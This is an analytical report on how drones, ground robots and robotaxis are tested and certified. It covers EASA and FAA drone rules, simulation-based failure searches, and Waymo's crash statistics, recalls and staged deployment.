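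In 2025, EASA consulted on two further methods to complete this system of declarations. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* reports that they cover the manufacturer's organisation, the flight manual and control of the drone's configuration, especially design changes. Controlling design changes matters for software that is updated every few months, though a bad update can still get through a well-managed process.

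The United States plans to rely on manufacturers' declarations for a much wider range of drones. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flights *beyond visual line of sight*, in which the pilot cannot see the drone. A manufacturer would test its drone against industry consensus standards that the FAA had accepted, then declare that the drone complied. The FAA would not have to issue a traditional type certificate for each design.

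The final text of the FAA's Part 108 rule was still not public on 3 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that White House officials had been reviewing it since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. The August 2025 proposal is the best guide to the rule, though the FAA may have changed the text since.

Consensus standards can adapt faster than regulations. Engineers who build drones help write these standards, but manufacturers' representatives also influence how hard the tests are. A failure search would count towards compliance only if a standard required or accepted one as a test method. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) argues that Part 108 could transform infrastructure inspection, but that American leadership in autonomous aviation depends on getting the safety architecture right.

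The most disputed part, on right of way, would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances. Ryan notes that there would be exceptions around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

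A small drone may have the legal right of way, but a pilot who cannot see it cannot give way. If testers assume that every crewed aircraft gives way, their simulations will miss the collisions that matter most. They should include helicopters that neither broadcast their position nor turn aside, even if the law would blame the helicopter pilot.

### Lighter terms beside a power line

The proposed Part 108 rule would let drones fly more freely near structures such as power lines, railways and pipelines, with the owner's permission, because crewed aircraft rarely fly within a few metres of a pylon. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has a similar policy for airspace within 50 feet (about 15 m) of a power line or railway. The CAA adopted a British version of SORA in 2025, and Britain aims to make flights beyond visual line of sight routine by 2027.

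These policies lower the risk of a mid-air collision by keeping the drone near the thing it must not hit. If the invented drone flew under the British policy, it would have to stay close to the line without coming too close:

$$\Box_{[0,60]}\,(3 \leq d \leq 15)$$

The robustness value at any moment would then be the smaller of $d-3$ and $15-d$. Its maximum would be 6, when the drone is 9 m from the wire. A controller that backs away sharply in a gust might now fail by going beyond 15 m. Engineers would need to repeat any search that used only the 3 m limit, because it would have scored a retreat to 40 m as extremely safe.

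### Drones that learned their task

Traditional aviation software standards require developers to trace each line of code to a written requirement, but a neural network that locates wires in images has no such lines to trace. For these systems, EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets out *learning assurance*. Developers define the conditions in which the network will work, show that the training and test data represent them, measure how well the network performs on new data, and monitor its inputs in service.

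The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. A drone that flies its whole inspection without a pilot able to intervene would therefore need evidence beyond this guidance. The paper also assumes that a system stops learning before release.

Failure searches fit well into learning assurance because they can show where the network stops working reliably in new conditions. They fit less well with SORA's definitions, under which a failure is a loss of function or a malfunction, and errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves. An analysis limited to single component failures could miss a case where glare causes a working camera system to give wrong output, as could the EU's "failure scenarios" for cars.

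### What the owner of the line still needs to know

SORA does not assess damage to critical infrastructure. EASA leaves this to a separate risk assessment, which the drone operator should carry out with the organisation responsible for the infrastructure. Aviation approval therefore does not establish how likely the drone is to hit a power line, which is the grid company's main question.

Two drones with the same approval could breach the 3 m limit at different rates. If the company orders 20,000 passes a year, a drone that breaches the limit once per million passes would do so once every 50 years on average. One that breaches it once per 60,000 passes would do so every three years on average, and 3,000 hours without a breach can only rule out rates higher than that.

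EASA's conditions for reusing a manufacturer's flight hours are a useful checklist for drone buyers, and buyers of ground robots could ask for the same things. The tests must have covered the full range of the operator's flights, including the limits. The testers must have used the same operating procedures and crew training as the operator, and the operator's maintenance must follow the designer's instructions. The designer must confirm that any difference in configuration does not invalidate the results.

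A buyer should ask the supplier to add the conditions at the buyer's site to its simulator and search for failures under them. For example, magnetic fields around live conductors can disturb a drone's compass, and passing trains create gusts that weather stations do not record. Port cranes move between inspections, and a chemical plant may have wet metal stairs or explosive gas. After the search, a short trial on site can check the simulator and the worst cases found. The trial cannot establish a low failure rate, because 100 runs without a failure rule out only rates above about 3%.

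The supplier may be reluctant to share its findings, as ANYbotics was with its release tests. A buyer has the most leverage before signing the contract. If the supplier will not hand over the full list, the buyer could ask for an independent engineer to inspect it.

The grid company needs limits on wind, light, temperature and distance that its staff can measure, because "suitable for outdoor inspection" is too vague to follow. SORA helps because one of its objectives requires operators to define and measure the environmental conditions for safe flight. But limits that protect people on the ground may be too loose to protect a wire 3 m from the drone.

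Staff need procedures for when a drone stops responding beside a live line or a robot blocks an escape route. The supplier cannot write these alone, because they depend on who can switch off the line or stop the trains. The plant and the supplier should rehearse the procedures together, including for cases that the failure search found.

The contract should require the supplier to announce each software update, describe what changed and provide new test results. It should also let the buyer delay the update or return to the old version. Delaying a security fix creates a different risk, so the buyer could install it right away and restrict the robot to easier work until the new test results arrive.

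### Robots on the ground and at sea

Legged and wheeled robots in European plants fall under the EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. Flying drones generally come under aviation law instead. Under the regulation, manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must take part if machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function.

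That condition is open to interpretation. A network that learned its task before sale and no longer changes may or may not count as self-evolving. A manufacturer could also let a network choose the robot's route while a conventional scanner stops it near people, and say that only the scanner performs a safety function. This is a good design if the scanner works in every case, which a failure search should test, for example with a person who approaches from a blind spot.

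Under the regulation, someone who alters a machine after sale may take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the manufacturer did not plan for the change and it requires new protective measures because it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change can be physical or digital, so a plant that installs its own navigation software could be in this position. Machines must also keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload, which would help an investigator but would not warn a buyer in advance.

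ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots such as factory arms. Its two parts cover the robot and the complete installation around it. The standard relies on set requirements and measurements, such as how far an arm travels before it stops. Fixed tests work well for such measurements. If an arm takes half a second to stop and a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the person covers 0.8 m before it stops, so the protective sensor has to detect the person from more than 0.8 m away. The standard does not cover drones and was not written for legged robots exploring a plant.

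Classification societies such as DNV set technical rules for ships and survey ships for compliance. When a firm uses a drone to inspect a cargo tank for such a survey, the society approves the firm, including its staff, procedures and equipment. This is closer to what an infrastructure owner needs than approval of the drone alone. DNV also publishes guidance on autonomous ships, but its sampling method for rare failures appeared as research, not as a rule for approving ships.

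### Where a failure search counts as evidence

European drone rules do not require a failure search, but they accept some of the evidence one could produce. At SAIL III, manufacturers can use simulation as evidence that a drone copes with adverse weather. A search over simulated gusts could qualify if the manufacturer justifies the validity of the simulated environment, as EASA requires. Operators can also use simulation to show that some procedures work, if they prove that the simulation represents reality well enough.

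EASA says that *induced-failure tests*, in which testers deliberately disable something such as a motor or radio link, may help to show that a design is safe, but authorities are still deciding how to handle them. For now, an operator can propose credit for them case by case. The flight-hours method gives no explicit credit for a search, however thorough, and the declarations at SAIL III depend on the published methods.

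There is a strong case for flight hours. They test the real drone in real air, so the results don't depend on a simulator's accuracy, and they can reveal problems that no engineer anticipated. An authority with few specialists can also check a flight log more easily than a search algorithm.

Flight-hour tests can underestimate risk because most of the hours are flown in easy conditions. Suppose a drone loses control only in strong wind, once every 100 hours, and strong wind makes up 1% of its test hours. Overall it loses control once in 10,000 hours, so it has a 74% chance of completing the 3,000 test hours without an event. If an operator then uses it on an exposed ridge where the wind is strong 20% of the time, it loses control once in 500 hours, twice as often as SAIL III allows. EASA's condition that tests represent the actual operation should prevent this, but only if somebody compares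 wind records from the tests with those from the operating site.

About 300 hours flown entirely in strong wind would have a 95% chance of exposing the problem, while ordinary flying would take 30,000 hours to reach the same chance. The shorter test is possible only because the tester already suspects the wind. A simulated search can give testers a reason to suspect it, and can try combinations of conditions that are too dangerous to fly.

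Fixed tests work best for properties that engineers can measure directly, such as stopping distance or radio range. They are much weaker for assessing how a drone behaves around an unfamiliar pylon, because the dangerous conditions may fall between the ones tested.

The most practical improvement would be for manufacturers to choose some of their test flights by searching for failures in simulation. EASA already expects test flights to include the limits of the drone's abilities. A manufacturer could base those flights on the worst results of the search, disclose the search settings, and fly the remaining hours in ordinary conditions. The authority should count the two groups separately and estimate the failure rate only from the ordinary flights, because the others are chosen to show how the drone fails.

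## Whether test results have held up in service

A service record can test two claims made before release: that the average rate of harm will be low, and that the developers have already found the kinds of failure that will occur.

Developers can correctly predict how often a system will fail but be wrong about the cause. Suppose the developers of the invented inspection drone predicted one breach of the 3 m limit per million passes, all caused by gusts. After two million passes, the drone has breached the limit twice, both times because of a kite string. The predicted rate was correct only by luck, and the engineers had prepared for gusts rather than kite strings.

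Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US market for paid robotaxi rides, is the best-documented case. It has published accounts of its tests, and its recall filings are public.

### What Waymo tested before release

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that Waymo ran before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Each test simulates a conflict that somebody else starts, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian jumping from the back of a delivery truck. Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober human driver who is watching the conflict. In each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, the software has to do at least as well as the model on both collisions and probable serious injuries.

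This reference driver is better than any real driver because it never looks away from the road. The model also compares braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever works best. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when another road user had started the conflict.

Waymo started with its scenarios for suburban Phoenix and added situations that its cars had recorded in denser areas. For example, encounters with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in the suburbs. The final set contained more than 13,000 scenarios, and the software met the criteria. Before each launch, engineers repeat about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies to check that the simulator does not produce fewer collisions than the real car.

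Waymo then checked the set against road tests with a human behind the wheel. When the driver takes over in such a test, engineers can simulate what the car would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) also used this method to count collisions that drivers had prevented. Kusano's team reviewed 419 of these simulated collisions, all in conflicts started by another road user. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them (25%). Of those 106, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways, an ordinary maneuver, in new ways.

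Waymo's set of 13,000 scenarios did not cover a quarter of the conflicts found on the road. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but further road tests would probably have revealed more. This is a good reason to distrust coverage figures based only on a developer's own list.

The tests also had a narrow purpose and left out sensor failures, conflicts that the robotaxi starts, and freeways, which the service did not then use. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes collision avoidance testing as one of several scenario-based programmes. Waymo also uses *simulated deployment*, which runs new software on large amounts of recorded driving to look for failures that the fixed scenarios miss.

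Kusano and colleagues used a fixed set of scenarios rather than searching for new ones for each release, because two releases are hard to compare if they face different tests. That reason is sensible, but a developer can use a fixed set and also run a search. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so the results do not predict a crash rate. Waymo's later record can therefore be consistent with the results, but it cannot confirm a predicted rate.

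### The average crash rate

According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse and 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

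Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 841 crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 185 crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers. With 185 crashes, chance alone could move the reduction only between about 79% and 85%. The larger uncertainty is whether the human drivers in the comparison faced the same roads and traffic.

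The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, independently examined roughly 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. This need not conflict with Waymo's 82%, since the two analyses cover different mileage and Waymo's figure includes only crashes that caused injuries.

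The average combines very different results from different cities. The same study found reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). An official deciding whether to allow robotaxis in another city would need to know which of these cities theirs resembles.

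Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from these figures. Versions no longer in use drove many of the 270 million miles. Even so, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Kalra and Paddock's mileage argument used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three deaths would be expected over 270 million miles. The rate is only a rough benchmark, because it is a national figure from 2013 that includes rural roads and freeways. The table shows what would be expected at different true rates.

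| True death rate of the robotaxis | Deaths expected in 270 million miles | Chance of two deaths or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of the human rate | 0.6 | 98% |
| The human rate | 2.9 | 44% |
| Twice the human rate | 5.9 | 7% |

Two deaths would be consistent with a fleet much safer than human drivers or one no safer at all. Even if there had been no deaths, the fleet would only just be approaching the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock called for.

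The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is better evidence because these crashes are more common than deaths. It supports a similar reduction in deaths if the share of serious crashes that are fatal is about the same for human and automated drivers. That assumption is weakest on freeways, where speeds are higher.

### Roadworks on the freeway

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Within six months its cars were driving into construction zones, and they did so again after a repair. The 2026 dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

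| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned roadworks in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software and begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
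| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |

On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The state regulator cited several cars that had entered an active construction closure, and another that had tried to get around highway patrol cars slowing the traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, but had not yet finished a remedy.

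These failures barely change the average. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, and even if they had caused five injury crashes, the 82% reduction would have fallen only to about 81.5%. But eleven entries without a collision do not show that entering a closed lane is safe. If the entries were independent, the result would still be compatible with a collision rate of up to 24% per entry. The people at risk include construction workers on foot.

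Waymo also knew about the roadworks problem after April, whereas the kite string was unforeseen. The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car inside them. The autumn incidents are therefore mainly evidence of faults in the repair and in how Waymo checked it. The new software may have handled the signs and cones of the spring incidents but not other layouts, or the simulated roadworks may have been easier to recognise than real ones.

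The second recall filed on 19 November concerned police officers and others directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. A search could have varied when the officer disappeared from view and for how long, but only in a simulator that included hand signals.

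### The school-bus fault

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. The official account, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), has enough detail for readers to judge whether earlier tests could have found the cause.

Waymo's software had long contained a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no harm around school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car moved off.

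A test could probably have caught this, since stopped school buses are common and engineers can state the rule precisely with the "until" operator of temporal logic. But the car would have passed a test that ended once it had stopped. It would also have passed one that counted only collisions, unless a simulated child happened to cross in front of it. The best check would have been to run the old and new releases side by side, as researchers did with ACAS X and TCAS, and look for scenarios in which only the new release made the car move off.

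Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus whose stop arm was still out. Engineers identified the cause in October after noticing that these events had become more frequent. Waymo validated a fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, and later recalled 3,067 vehicles. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

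People outside Waymo also found the problem with school buses. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about an incident in Atlanta, and the school district in Austin, Texas, sent the agency a letter documenting 19 incidents.

As with the roadworks problem, the violations continued after a correction that had passed its checks. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place, according to Claims Journal.

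An operator can narrow the conditions of use until a repair is ready. In May 2026, Waymo reported in a recall filing (NHTSA, 2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. By then it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement letter.

The filings do not list a broken component as the cause of any of these cases. Under the EU's definition, the cases would not be "failures", although in each one a car did something that a stated safety rule forbids.

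### Using service data to correct the estimates

Service data can disprove an optimistic estimate much faster than they can confirm it. Suppose the invented drone's developers estimated one breach per million passes. Two breaches in the first 100,000 passes would be strong evidence against that estimate, because the chance of seeing at least two at that rate is about one in 200. If the drone completed 100,000 passes without a breach, the operator could rule out only rates above about one breach per 33,000 passes.

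Incident reports should also state how many times the incident could have happened. Twelve citations for passing stopped school buses is a rate 100 times higher if the fleet met 1,000 stopped buses than if it met 100,000. The operator usually has the data to work this out, so a regulator should ask for both the number of incidents and the number of opportunities.

Waiting for accidents is slow, so safety engineers also use *leading indicators*, which measure events that tend to precede accidents, such as near misses. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested two of them on recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The indicators were *distance headway*, the gap to the vehicle in front, and *time-to-collision*, the time left before two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction.

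The paper scored each indicator by how well it separated crashes from normal driving. If one crash and one stretch of normal driving were picked at random, the crash would score as more dangerous 88% of the time on distance headway and 83% of the time on time-to-collision. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

An indicator that scores 88% is still a poor alarm for individual events. A typical threshold might catch 80% of crashes but also flag 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 contained a crash, the indicator would flag about 2,000 normal stretches for every crash. It is more useful for comparing whole months or software versions. Near-crashes were almost four times as common as crashes in these recordings, so a change in their rate should show up in about a quarter of the distance needed to detect the same change in the crash rate.

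There are two reasons for caution. The recordings came from human drivers, and an automated car that reacts faster might safely leave a smaller gap. More seriously, neither indicator would necessarily have revealed Waymo's recent problems. For example, a robotaxi alone in a closed freeway lane would score well on distance headway. Operators therefore also need indicators of rule-breaking, such as the number of closed lanes entered per thousand closed lanes passed.

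Developers can turn incidents into tests. Waymo adds conflicts from the road to its test scenarios, either as recorded or as a set of variations. The variations matter because a recording shows how other people responded to the old software, so if the new version brakes earlier, a cyclist in the recording will not react to the change.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, a program that generates new crashes from patterns in real ones. It divides a crash into four stages: a road user forms an intention, notices the risk, makes an emergency response and collides. In real crashes, drivers tend to brake harder as the collision approaches, and CrashSim reproduces this. Two competing programs mostly had the other vehicle accelerate into the conflict. Software tuned on such scenarios might become good at avoiding collisions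 that seldom happen. But crashes between human drivers may also be a poor guide to mistakes that only robotaxis make.

Service failures can also change the rules. NHTSA's plan for tests of driving behaviour followed the school-bus and construction-zone incidents, and in July 2026 its administrator called on companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews, Claims Journal reported.

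### Who bears the risk that testing leaves

If service data reveal failures that tests missed, the public has already been exposed to them. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) centres its critique of the EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles on this problem. Eriksson argues that regulators cannot fully inspect or verify how such a vehicle will behave in open traffic, and that the rules therefore limit where it may drive, require tests of the whole system's behaviour rather than the mechanisms of its parts, and rely more on road testing and on surveillance after approval.

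In Eriksson's view, the third change removes the boundary between testing and use. Approval never resolves the uncertainty, and regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles are on the market. The public become subjects in an experiment that has no clear end. Unlike passengers, pedestrians and road workers cannot choose whether to take part.

The usual reply is that neither test driving nor simulation can reveal every rare event before release, so some have to be discovered in service. Delaying release can also be harmful. If Waymo's figures are right, keeping its cars off the road until June 2026 would have led to 841 more injury-causing crashes, although nobody could have known that number at the start.

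Staged release is meant to keep deployment small while uncertainty is greatest. Waymo starts in a small area under limited conditions and expands as evidence accumulates. Suppose a hidden fault injures one person per million miles, and engineers need 44 days to respond, which was the time between the first known school-bus event and the start of the repair. If each car drives 100 miles a day, a fleet of 100 would cause about 0.4 injuries in that time, and a fleet of 4,000 about 18.

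However, such a fault will often go unnoticed in a small fleet. In this example, there is a 64% chance that no injury occurs in the 44 days, so the operator could expand the fleet without knowing about the fault. Leading indicators help if the fault causes many harmless violations for each injury, as the school-bus fault apparently did.

The reply to Eriksson is convincing for rare events, but not for every failure found in service. Stopped school buses and lanes closed with cones are common, and engineers can reproduce both on a test track without endangering anyone. An operator that first discovers such problems around the public should have found them in testing.

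Staged release also needs someone other than the operator with the power to stop it. California had that power because it issues the permits, and the state's restrictions will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. In Europe, the annual cap on each vehicle type crudely limited expansion, so good reporting matters more as the Commission lifts the cap.

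Staged deployment should apply to software updates as well as to new cities. Waymo had years of driverless experience when it issued the August 2025 release. It had deployed that release broadly by mid-September, before its monitoring recorded the first school-bus event. Keeping a new version on a small part of the fleet for longer would delay useful fixes, but it would also limit how many cars are affected by a new fault.
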